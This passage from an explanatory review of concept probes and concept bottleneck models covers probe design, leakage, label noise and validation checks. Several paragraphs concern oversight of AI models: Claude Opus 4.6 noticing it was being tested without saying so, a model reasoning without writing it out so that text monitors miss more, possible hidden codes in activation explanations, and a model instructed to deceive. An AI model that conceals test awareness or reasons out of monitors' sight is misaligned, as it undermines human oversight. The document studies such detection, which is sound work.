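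The second test used medical records to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The hospital already had a model based on laboratory values and similar measurements, with an AUROC of 0.60. Feng and colleagues kept its prediction as an input and let BC-LLM add four concepts from doctors' notes. With 1,000 patients for training and 500 for testing, the AUROC rose to 0.64, although the 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.70 includes the old value. Four clinicians rated the relevance of the concepts from 1 to 3 without knowing which method had produced them. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, while those from the other methods and the original model's main features averaged at most 2.1. Some concepts suggested practical steps, such as making sure patients have a follow-up appointment.

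A builder can also limit a language model's influence directly. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) uses a language model's ratings of each feature's relevance to set how likely that feature is to enter a sparse model. A builder who doubts the ratings can adjust one parameter to make these probabilities more similar, so that the selection depends more on the data.

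## Applying concept probes to language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer computes a separate activation for each token. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations of 4,096 numbers each. The probe's builder therefore has to choose a token position as well as a layer.

Concepts in text are often abstract, which makes their labels less certain. For "ambition", Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote a definition and used GPT-4o to label each text by it. They refined the prompt until more than 90% of GPT-4o's labels matched the labels students had given to at least 360 examples, some of which were quite subjective. A probe's 92% accuracy on such labels measures its agreement with GPT-4o, which is sometimes wrong.

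An image classifier gives one answer per image, while a language model repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next token and adds one token to the text. Editing the activation at one token can therefore change everything the model writes afterwards. The simplest way to avoid this is to train a classifier on the activations, so that the model classifies texts instead of writing them.

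### Last token, average or every token

Models such as Llama compute each token's activation from that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text, so it is a natural choice. The main alternative is the average over all $N$ tokens,

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} z_t.$$

The average works well for short texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that, on texts of one to three sentences, it gave more accurate probes than the last token at most layers of Llama-3-8B, although the gap narrowed in deeper layers. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) also got slightly better results from averages when classifying short biographies.

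Averaging activations over a longer text can hide a concept. Suppose a story begins with 150 words unrelated to ambition, and a linear probe gives each a logit of −2. A 15-word sentence expressing ambition follows, with a logit of 4 at each word. At the last word, the score is 0.98. But the logit of the average activation is the average of the logits, which is (150 × (−2) + 15 × 4)/165 = −1.45. This gives a score of only 0.19.

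Abdelwahab and colleagues saw this effect in 50 stories about each concept. Every story had three paragraphs of ten sentences, and the concept appeared only in the two sentences that linked the paragraphs. They applied the probe after each word, at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B. The average "ambition" score across the stories rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it afterwards. This pattern disappeared when they used a running average of the activations instead.

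Probing every token takes little compute, because a linear probe needs only one multiplication per entry of the activation, and many probes can share the same activations. In one example, the scores for "ambition" and "investigation" rose in different parts of the same sentence. The scores varied more at the start of a sentence, partly because its meaning was not yet clear. A monitor that reacts to a single high score will therefore probably raise more false alarms than one that averages scores over several words. The stories were an easy test, since a language model wrote them and the researchers kept only those in which their GPT-4o classifier found the concept in exactly the intended sentences.

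### Scoring a text against twenty keywords

Marks and colleagues built a concept bottleneck for text without concept labels. They wanted a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies, but the training data contained only male professors and female nurses. A classifier could get every training example right using only the words "he" and "she". The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

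Marks and colleagues' method, concept bottleneck probing, adapts an earlier technique for medical images. It starts with 20 keywords, ten about nursing (such as "nurse", "triage" and "medication") and ten about academic life (such as "professor", "tenure" and "dissertation"). They ran each keyword through Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and recorded the activation vector of its last token in the penultimate layer. They then centred these vectors by subtracting their average, $\bar c$.

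Centring matters because the vectors have a large part in common. Suppose two keywords have the vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so nearly any text would score about the same on both. Subtracting their average, $(10, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which point in opposite directions.

For a biography with average activation $\bar z$, the score for keyword $j$ is the cosine similarity

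$$s_j = \frac{\bar z \cdot (c_j - \bar c)}{\|\bar z\|\,\|c_j - \bar c\|}.$$

A logistic regression then predicts the profession from the 20 scores alone. In the table, "matches gender" is the share of answers in which the classifier called a man a professor or a woman a nurse. A classifier that ignores gender would score 50%.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
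|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the full activation | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Twenty keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The keywords removed most of the classifier's dependence on gender, although nothing in the method's input identified gender as the problem. Some dependence remained, probably because the keyword vectors are themselves associated with gender. Suppose the first number in an activation is high for medicine and low for academia, and the second is high for text about women. If the centred vector for "nurse" is $(0.8, 0.6)$, a male professor at $(-1, -1)$ scores −0.99 on "nurse" and a female professor at $(-1, 1)$ scores −0.14. The classifier would then be more likely to mistake the woman for a nurse.

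SHIFT, the method that Marks and colleagues proposed, did better. It uses sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features, and estimates how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy. The researchers looked at texts that activated each of the 67 features this gave, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, such as one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women. Setting these to zero raised the accuracy to 88.5%. Retraining the final classifier on the same one-sided data then made it as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data.

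The keyword method requires someone to know which evidence should count, while SHIFT relies on a person to recognise which of the discovered features should be ignored. SHIFT also takes far more computation to set up, since Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders on about 2 billion tokens each, whereas the keyword vectors require running the model on 20 words. The comparison covers one small model and one pair of professions, and a different keyword list might have narrowed the gap.

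### Concept Layers

*Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) inserts the concepts into the language model, so that its later layers receive an activation rebuilt from concept scores, whereas a keyword classifier replaces the rest of the model. The design resembles the concept detour of Dominici and colleagues, but it computes the maps to and from the concepts directly instead of training them.

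The earlier layers turn the name or description of each concept into an activation, which the method scales to length 1. These vectors form the rows of a matrix $M$. For an input with activation $z$, the concept scores and the rebuilt activation are

$$s = Mz, \qquad z' = M^{+}s,$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$. It gives the shortest activation that has these scores, provided that no concept vector is a combination of the others. Dividing $s$ by the length of $z$ gives cosine similarities, which a person can sort to see the strongest concepts.

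Suppose the concepts are "Cuisine", with the vector $(1, 0, 0)$, and "Economy", with the vector $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. A review with the activation $(1, 2, 5)$ scores 1 on "Cuisine" and 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 on "Economy". The rebuilt activation is $(1, 2, 0)$. The third number is lost because both concept vectors are zero in that position. If a user halves the "Economy" score to 1.1, the rebuilt activation becomes $(1, 0.625, 0)$, which still scores 1 on "Cuisine". The edit requires no search and doesn't change the scores of the other listed concepts.

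Bidusa and Markovitch tested this on a sentence encoder with six layers and activations of 384 numbers, using 100 concepts. At least 284 of the 384 dimensions are therefore lost at the concept layer. To compensate, they retrained the later layers to reproduce the original model's activations, a step they call welding. The earlier layers have to stay frozen because the concept vectors come from them. Welding took 15 passes through the data, at 22 to 30 minutes each on one GPU.

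The concepts came from Wikipedia's category system. A search starts with broad categories and favors subcategories whose scores vary more across the texts than the parent category's scores do. For Yelp reviews, this produced sensible entries such as "Food and drink", "Pubs" and "Economy", but also "Potato museums". High variation shows that a concept's direction separates the texts, but a person may still not find the concept's name useful.

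The table gives the results for one concept layer with concepts chosen for each dataset. The tasks were to sort news articles by topic (AG News), reviews into positive and negative (Yelp) and encyclopaedia entries by subject (DBpedia).

| | AG News | Yelp | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, accuracy | 91.6% | 90.8% | 98.3% |
| Concept layer with a new classifier, accuracy | 91.9% | 90.8% | 98.3% |
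| Concept layer with the old classifier, accuracy | 90.9% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Concept layer with the old classifier, agreement with the original | 96.1% | 94.4% | 99.0% |

Adding the concept layer didn't reduce accuracy with a new classifier on top, but accuracy fell by up to 1.3 percentage points with the old one. With the old classifier, the model also classified about one Yelp review in 18 differently. Concepts chosen from general text did worse on Yelp, where accuracy with the old classifier fell to 87.7%. We can't tell from these figures whether the concept names matter, because 100 random directions might also preserve accuracy after the same retraining.

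To demonstrate an edit, Bidusa and Markovitch imagined a user who wants recommendations and doesn't care about prices. They scaled down the "Economy" score of each Yelp review. The classification of some reviews that complained about cost then changed from negative to positive. One praised a "helpful and courteous" waiter and a good salad, but objected to paying $60 for a dinner of burger, fries and water.

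This edit would count as harmful when measured by intervenability, because the reviewers really were dissatisfied and the new verdicts contradict the labels. The edit changes what the verdict is about to suit one user rather than correcting a mistake. Bidusa and Markovitch give only three examples and call the experiment a proof of concept. The examples don't show how often the edit also changes the verdict on reviews that never mention money.

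### From a concept score to a generated word

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) compared how an edit changes a probe's output with how it changes the word the model produces. They gave the model each of the 60 statements in a personality questionnaire and asked it to name which of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, the statement belonged to. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the trait from the last token's activation, leaving out one statement at a time for testing.

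In all the models Harada and Hamada compared, accuracy rose sharply in the early layers and levelled off at a high level about a fifth of the way through. Models with 2 to 3 billion parameters gave similar curves to models with 7 to 8 billion. Earlier studies had found personality mainly in later layers, but they looked at how a model expresses a personality in its own replies. Harada and Hamada suggest that recognising a trait in a statement requires less processing than expressing one. The layer that best detects a concept in what a model reads may therefore be the wrong one for detecting it in what the model is about to write.

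They then looked for neurons that respond to one trait more than to the others. To switch a statement from one trait to another, they set the neurons for the new trait to very high values and those for the old trait to very low ones. For some traits, the probe detected the new trait more than 80% of the time. The trait name the model generated changed less reliably, with effects of up to roughly 50%, and sometimes changed to a third trait. Canby and colleagues had similar trouble making edits both complete and selective.

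The probe's response is the weaker test because the researchers chose these neurons for how well they separate the traits, which is also what the probe learned to do. The edit was far from precise, since it changed the top 30% of neurons. The model also had to generate only one word from a fixed list, which is much simpler than writing a paragraph.

### Descriptions in free text

Several newer tools describe an activation without a fixed list of concepts. The Jacobian lens is the closest of these to a linear probe. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe and improve it in *Circuits Updates*. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. This map turns an activation into a list of words for the concepts it represents.

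Some positions contribute mostly noise to this average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey therefore group similar activations and compute a separate Jacobian for each group. They then learn how much weight to give each group, which mostly means discarding the bad groups. They also filter out spurious words. The new version was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

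Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions of activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model, one to turn an activation into text and the other to turn that text back into the activation. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, so the text has to carry as much of the activation's information as possible.

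This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that rebuilds the activation well but misleads a human reader. The descriptions do seem plausible, though, and in tests on three Claude models they became more informative as training went on. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

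Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model detected that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, the measured rate of such awareness was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model's output never mentioned it. The method also gave a rate of about 4% on ordinary use, which involved no test, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence by itself. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic, which is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their findings with independent methods.

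Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Activation Oracles as language models trained to answer questions about their own activations, including questions about undesirable behaviour that fine-tuning has introduced.

With a fixed list of concepts, the score for "ambition" comes from the same formula on every input, so a builder can measure its error rate on labelled examples and set an alarm threshold. Free-text descriptions of similar activations may use different words, and someone has to decide whether they mean the same thing. Describing the activations at every token also takes far more computation than running a linear probe on them. If descriptions keep mentioning something unexpected, a builder using both approaches can collect labelled examples of it and train a probe to measure how often it occurs.

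Demand for both kinds of tool is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only text may therefore miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly, so that developers can catch misbehaviour as it happens.

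## Checking that the concept scores mean what their names say

A score called "water" is useful only if it is high for pictures with water and low for pictures without it. Researchers often have no true concept labels to check this against, so they tend to report how accurately the concept head classifies the images instead. This is weak evidence, because a head can classify images accurately even if its concept scores have nothing to do with their names.

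### Accurate answers from meaningless concepts

Suppose we replace the two probes in the bear network with random formulas and call the results "wings" and "wheels". The "wings" score is $z_1 + z_2$ and the "wheels" score is $z_1 - 2z_2$. If a concept head gives each a weight of 1 and adds a constant of −0.5, its grizzly logit is

$$(z_1 + z_2) + (z_1 - 2z_2) - 0.5 = 2z_1 - z_2 - 0.5.$$

This formula is the same as the original head's, so the two agree on every photo. For the bear in the river, the explanation would be that wings contributed +3 to grizzly and wheels contributed −3.

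Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this under three assumptions. The activations lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, which can be far fewer than the $d$ numbers in each activation. The original head is linear until the last step, which turns logits into probabilities. There are at least $m$ concept scores, each a random weighted sum of the activation's entries. (The scores may also pass through a reversible function such as the sigmoid, which the head then has to undo.)

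Let the columns of $U$ be $m$ perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, and let the rows of $P$ be the random directions. The scores are $s = Pz$, and the head can recover the activation exactly:

$$z = U(PU)^{+}s,$$

where $^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse. It then applies the original head's weights. Both steps are linear, so a single linear head can do both.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. Enough random projections will still roughly preserve the distances between them. The number needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface, but only with the logarithm of $d$. Recovering the answers may then take a nonlinear head. Srivastava and colleagues had earlier proved an upper bound on the expected squared error for linear heads, without assuming a low dimension. The bound falls linearly as random concepts are added,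 and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as entries in the activation.

On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues froze a set of random directions and trained only the head. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier trained on the full activation. Bottlenecks with concepts from Broden, ConceptNet and GPT-3 did only slightly better than the same number of random directions. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, CUB and a synthetic dataset.

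This makes it hard to compare concept lists of different lengths. In the earlier comparison of lists from Broden, ConceptNet and GPT-3, longer lists gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-100. Random directions would also do better as their number grew, so the ranking may reflect list length more than concept quality.

A meaningful concept can also appear in the wrong explanation. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises cats using "body paint" and "doors", which are vehicle concepts. The paper arranges the classes in a tree with a small set of concepts at each fork, so images on the animal branch are classified mostly without vehicle concepts. It reports that the tree matches the accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck with the same total number of concepts, and that random concepts help the tree less.

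### Random words as concept names

In a related test on the CUB birds, De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept name with "bird" followed by a random dictionary word, such as "bird pizza". The prefix made the labelling model more likely to find the concept in some images. They then labelled the images and trained the probes as usual, so this tests the labelling step as well as the head.

With VLG-CBM's labelling method, random words used as concepts gave nearly the same accuracy as the original network. The method's detector looks for each concept only in certain classes. If "bird pizza" is assigned only to the cardinal class, every image labelled with it shows a cardinal, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the class.

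When the detector checked every concept on every image, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random names. Real names then did slightly better when explanations were short. In M-CBM, real names had a clear advantage with three to five concepts per decision, but almost none with ten or more. Part of that advantage may come from the example images that GPT-4.1 normally sees with each concept name, which De Santis and colleagues left out for the random names.

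Short explanations therefore make accuracy more informative, which is one reason to limit the number of effective concepts. But short explanations don't solve the problem, since random words still did much better than chance.

### Training images unlike the task's images

A probe that learned "water" from swimming pools may miss a brown river. The concept is the same, but the images differ. This problem, called covariate shift, can affect any probe trained on a general collection such as Broden.

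Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a result from the theory of domain adaptation. The probe's average error on the task is at most the sum of four terms:

- its error on the kind of images it was trained on
- half of a measure of how far apart the two sets of images are
- an allowance for the limited number of examples
- the combined error, on both sets, of the best single probe for the two.

They treat the last term as negligible, on the grounds that one rule should work for both sets if the concept keeps its meaning.

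The builder can estimate the distance between the sets without concept labels by training a simple classifier to tell from an activation which of the two datasets the image came from. If the classifier gets a share $\varepsilon$ of new images wrong, the distance is approximately $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. This gives 0 if the classifier can only guess ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) and 1.6 if it is wrong 10% of the time.

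The result is often useless as a guarantee. Half of 1.6 is 0.8, so a probe with no errors on its own images could still be wrong on up to 80% of the task images. The estimate is more useful for comparing possible training sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues paired four synthetic datasets in every combination and found a correlation above 0.9 between the distance and the actual generalisation error, which is the gap between a probe's error on the two sets.

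For CUB and Broden, the correlation was above 0.85, but this is weaker evidence because two datasets give only four pairings. Also, the positive examples came from one dataset and the negative examples from the other, so a probe could do well in training by learning to tell the datasets apart. That probably made the correlation higher than it would be in ordinary use.

The estimate can also give false alarms, since the classifier might separate the datasets by something harmless such as image sharpness. And it can't detect a change in meaning. Schmalwasser and colleagues had to match "upperparts" in CUB with "body" in Broden, which is not quite the same concept.

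### Surrogate labels with systematic mistakes

Labelling the task's own images avoids covariate shift, but when a model supplies the labels, some of them are wrong. The effect of these errors depends on whether they follow a pattern.

With the cross-entropy loss, each image pushes the weights of a linear probe by an amount proportional to

$$(\text{label} - \text{score}) \times z.$$

If the label is too high by $\delta$, the mistake adds an extra push of $\delta z$. The mistakes do no harm if these pushes cancel out, which means that for every concept $k$ and every entry $j$ of the activation,

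$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_k\, z_j] = 0.$$

Suppose $z_1$ is 1 for pictures with a watery texture and −1 for the rest, and a labelling model wrongly marks two pictures as containing a boat. If only one of them has water, the mistakes add pushes of 1 and −1 to the weight of $z_1$, which cancel. If both have water, the pushes add up to 2, and the probe's boat score starts to rise with watery texture. Labelling more images with the same model doesn't fix this, because the pushes keep adding up.

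Random flips don't cancel perfectly, because each flip moves a yes-or-no label away from the truth. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, 75% of the images with the concept are labeled 1, and so are 25% of the images without it. A good probe then learns scores near 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0. These scores are less confident but still on the right side of 0.5.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring the average size of the error in surrogate labels and its correlation with the entries of the activation. They tested labels for 50 of the CUB concepts from CLIP, DINOv3 (a newer image model) and the object detector Grounding DINO. For all three, the errors correlated significantly with the activations, so the errors were systematic.

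Human annotators may have made some of these errors. *Measuring What Matters* reviews the ten datasets that appear most often in concept bottleneck research and finds noisy concept labels in six of them, including CUB. It also reports missing labels in CUB.

The way the builder asks for labels matters too. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with the human ones for 293 CUB attributes.

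| What GPT-4.1 received | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Concept name, 25 images in a grid | 65.9% |
| The same, plus 25 example images of the concept | 69.5% |
| Name and examples, one image at a time | 74.0% |

Labelling one image at a time would raise the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

### The Elements experiment

The clearest test uses Elements, a synthetic dataset in which the true concepts are known exactly. Each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and belongs to one of 36 classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained probes in eight ways and gave each set of scores to two heads, an ordinary trained one and a fixed rule that correctly maps true concepts to classes. The trained head can adapt to whatever the scores contain, but the fixed rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

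| How the probe was trained | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Out-of-domain images, such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
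| Task images, CLIP labels | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Guessing would score 0.03. The trained heads were almost perfect in every row, so their accuracy doesn't show which probes failed. Testing a probe on the kind of image it was trained on doesn't show this either, since the out-of-domain probe scored 0.98 on such images.

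Even concept accuracy on the task can be misleadingly high or low. The probe in the second row got 30% of the concepts wrong, but the fixed rule was right 99% of the time. The probe's directions were very close to the ideal ones (cosine similarity 0.97). Most likely, the scores ranked the concepts correctly and only the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was misplaced.

Comparing directions can't replace checking the scores, though. The probe trained on randomly noisy labels worked well even though its cosine similarity to the ideal directions was only 0.02. Two directions can differ greatly and still give similar scores if the activations hardly vary along the difference.

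Grounding DINO's errors had the lowest average correlation with the activations, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore call it the preferred labeller by this criterion, but its probe was by far the worst with the fixed rule. The three correlations are so close that the ranking may mean little.

The measure also has a likely flaw. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts, which they attribute to its training on natural photographs. Suppose it never detects stripes. The label error is then −1 for striped objects and 0 for the others, which is the true label with its sign reversed. This error therefore correlates with each entry of the activation as strongly as "striped" does. If the network spreads that concept over many entries, every correlation is low, even though the labels contain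 no information about stripes. The average size of the error doesn't reveal the problem either. If a quarter of the objects are striped, it is 0.25, the same as if 25% of the labels were flipped at random.

A probe could reach a concept accuracy of 0.85 by mostly answering "absent", though not by always doing so. Each object has only three of the concepts. If the 36 classes were built from three shapes, three textures and four colours, there would be ten concepts, and a probe that always answered "absent" would be right 70% of the time. A probe that detected half of the concepts that are present and raised no false alarms would be right 85% of the time.

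But missed concepts alone probably don't explain the 0.04. In this example, getting the shape right and guessing the rest at random would give the correct answer one time in 12, or 0.08. The probe probably also gave the wrong colours or textures the highest scores. Reporting accuracy separately for present and absent concepts would make such failures easier to see.

Simple shapes on a white background are an unusually hard test for a detector trained on photographs, so we can't use the 0.04 to predict how well its labels would do on birds or street scenes.

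The fixed-rule test needs a task whose rule is known. *Measuring What Matters* offers a generator for such tasks that draws robots from nine yes-or-no body parts. The user sets the rule that determines a robot's type from its parts, and can make some parts hard to see or add noise to the labels.

### Leakage

A score can match its name and still contain other information, which is called leakage. Suppose the "water" probe scores every photo with water above 0.5 and every photo without water below 0.5, so it makes no mistakes. If otters in water score about 0.7 and bears in water score about 0.9, a head can use the "water" score to tell the animals apart, even though both are in water.

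A mislabelled concept is a different fault. A "water" probe that responds to the colour blue has the wrong name, even if its score gives no information about the animal beyond what the colour gives. The two faults need separate tests because fixing one may not fix the other.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores $s$ add about the answer $y$ for someone who already knows the true concepts $a$:

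$$I(y; s \mid a) = H(y \mid a) - H(y \mid s, a).$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The leakage estimate is the difference in average loss on new examples between a classifier trained on the true concepts and one trained on the true concepts plus the scores. If the losses are 0.60 and 0.45, the estimated leakage is 0.15.

In tests on simulated data with controlled amounts of leakage, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all settings. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gave the most reliable results. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so small values shouldn't be taken literally.

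The measure cannot detect leakage when the true concepts already determine the answer, because $H(y \mid a)$ is then zero. In Elements, shape, colour and texture determine the class, and Schmalwasser and colleagues got estimates of 0.005 or less for all four probes trained with true labels. But a second leakage score, NICC, for which zero means no leakage, was 0.56 for the error-free probe. The same problem arises in CUB when all birds of a species share the same attribute labels.

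One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the head receives it, so that bears and otters in water would both get a 1. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compares bottleneck models with and without such yes-or-no concepts. On CUB, accuracy was 67.3% with them and 67.5% without them. On CIFAR-100, it was 38.0% with them and 39.3% without them. Park's own model also passes yes-or-no concepts to the head but accounts for how they occur together. It reached 72.4% on CUB, and Park reports that it doesn't leak. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which yes-or-no concepts did leak, though less than probabilities. They can leak because a pattern of mistakes across many concepts can still identify a class.

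Oracle replacement is a simpler test, in which the builder gives the head the true concept labels instead of the scores. Accuracy may fall because the head relied on information in the scores other than the concepts, or because it was not trained on values of exactly 0 and 1. To rule out the second cause, the builder can train another head on the true labels. If that head is still less accurate than the one trained on the scores, and both are equally flexible, the scores contain information that the true labels lack.

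Another test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images, then retrain both the probe and the head. The new probe's directions are essentially arbitrary, so any accuracy that remains doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. If accuracy is also unchanged after the within-class shuffle suggested earlier for probes, the original scores may contain little information beyond the class.

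### Why the bottleneck doesn't keep information out

Almudévar and colleagues attribute leakage to the training loss of concept bottleneck models, which doesn't keep extra information out of a component. Training for the task even encourages such information if it helps with the answer.

They measured this by leaving known properties off the concept list and calculating how much of the uncertainty about those properties the model's components removed, beyond what the listed concepts already removed. They used MPI3D and Shapes3D, two image sets with known properties such as an object's shape and position. In MPI3D, for example, the task was to identify the shape, and the list left out horizontal position.

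Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty to the loss. For yes-or-no concepts, it is proportional to

$$\gamma \sum_j \big(f_j(x) - t_j\big)^2,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the component for concept $j$ and the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Bears and otters in water therefore have the same target for "water", and the penalty pushes their scores together. Training also adds random noise to each component, which hides small remaining differences. The setting $\gamma$ controls the strength of the penalty.

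The table compares an ordinary bottleneck model with the strictest version of the new one. "Unlisted information" is the proportional reduction in uncertainty about task-related properties that are not on the concept list.

| Dataset | Unlisted information, ordinary | Unlisted information, minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
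| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the listed concepts reveal little about the answer, so most of the ordinary model's accuracy came from information that was not supposed to be there. Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point on any dataset. The ordinary model also retained properties irrelevant to the task, such as an object's vertical position in MPI3D, and the penalty removed these completely.

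The remedy works much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, it removed hardly any of the unlisted information but still lowered accuracy by three points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for varied images.

The penalty also makes it clearer how to edit a score, because each concept value now has a standard score that a user can enter. In the ordinary models, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error, because the corrections erased leaked information. With a weak or moderate penalty, corrections helped more than in the other models, except on the animal photographs, where all the models did about equally well.

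Choosing $\gamma$ is difficult because in practice nobody has labels for the unlisted properties. Almudévar and colleagues found that two measures computed from the listed concepts alone can guide the choice. Centred kernel alignment compares the similarities between images according to the model with those according to the concept labels. The oracle information score measures whether the components predict each other's concepts more than the true concepts predict one another.

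They train the whole network this way. If the network is frozen, a builder can add the same penalty when training the probe, but a linear probe can remove differences only through its choice of direction.

### A sequence of checks

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. They test only the scores, and a causal test is needed to find out whether the original network uses the concepts. "No labels" means a check needs no true concept labels for the task.

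1. Compare with random directions (no labels). Train the same head on an equal number of random directions, with the same limit on concepts per decision. If the named concepts aren't clearly better, their accuracy is no evidence that the names are right.
2. Measure the shift (no labels). If the probe's training images come from another dataset, train a classifier to tell their activations from those of the task images. Choose the training set that is hardest to distinguish from the task.
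3. Shuffle and retrain (no labels beyond those used to train the probe). Shuffle the training labels across all images, then only within each class, and compare the accuracy with that of the real model.
4. Round the scores (no labels). Replace each score with 0 or 1 and retrain the head. A large drop means that the head relied on fine differences between scores. These may be leakage or honest uncertainty, so a drop is a reason to run the later checks.
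5. Label a sample of task images by hand, with extra examples of rare concepts. For each concept, report the AUROC, the share of present concepts that the probe finds, and the share of its flags that are right.
6. Compare any surrogate labels with the same sample. Look for mistakes that cluster in one class or against one background, and for concepts that the labeller never finds.
7. Apply a fixed rule from concepts to classes, if experts can state one. A trained head that succeeds where the rule fails is probably compensating for scores that don't match their names.
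8. Train a head on the true concepts and compare it with the head trained on the scores. Then estimate the leakage with the method of Makonnen and colleagues, unless the true concepts already determine the answer.

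## Checking whether the original network uses the concepts

Even a probe whose scores match their names may detect a concept that the network never uses.

Suppose we replace the bear network's head, $2z_1 - z_2 - 0.5$, with one that computes $1.5 - z_2$. For the photo of the bear in the river, the activation is $(1, 2)$, so both heads give a logit of −0.5. This is a probability of 0.38 for grizzly, so the network classifies the photo as an otter with either head. The "muscular body" probe, $z_1 - 1.5$, is as accurate as before, but the new head does not use $z_1$, the only number the probe reads.

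Editing the activation to $(3, 2)$ raises the "muscular body" score to 0.82. With the original head, this edit brought the probability of grizzly to 0.97, but with the new head the probability stays at 0.38.

The edit to $(3, 3.5)$, which also holds the "water" score steady, is more misleading. With the new head, it lowers the probability of grizzly to 0.12 because the head responds to $z_2$, which the edit raised only to stop the "water" score from falling. A user who sees "muscular body" go up and "water" stay the same might instead conclude that the network treats muscles as evidence against a bear. An edit is therefore worth running both with and without the other concepts held fixed. If the effect appears only when they are fixed, the compensating change may be responsible.

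Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They studied a truth probe while the model, instructed to deceive, answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

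Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The shared features had an advantage because one ranking selected them for their effect on the answer. The effect on the probe's output is more informative, because the probe-only features moved that output about five times as far as the shared features did but changed fewer than half as many answers. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with the shared features changing 12% of the answers and the probe-only features 8.5%.

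### Erasing a concept or setting it to its opposite

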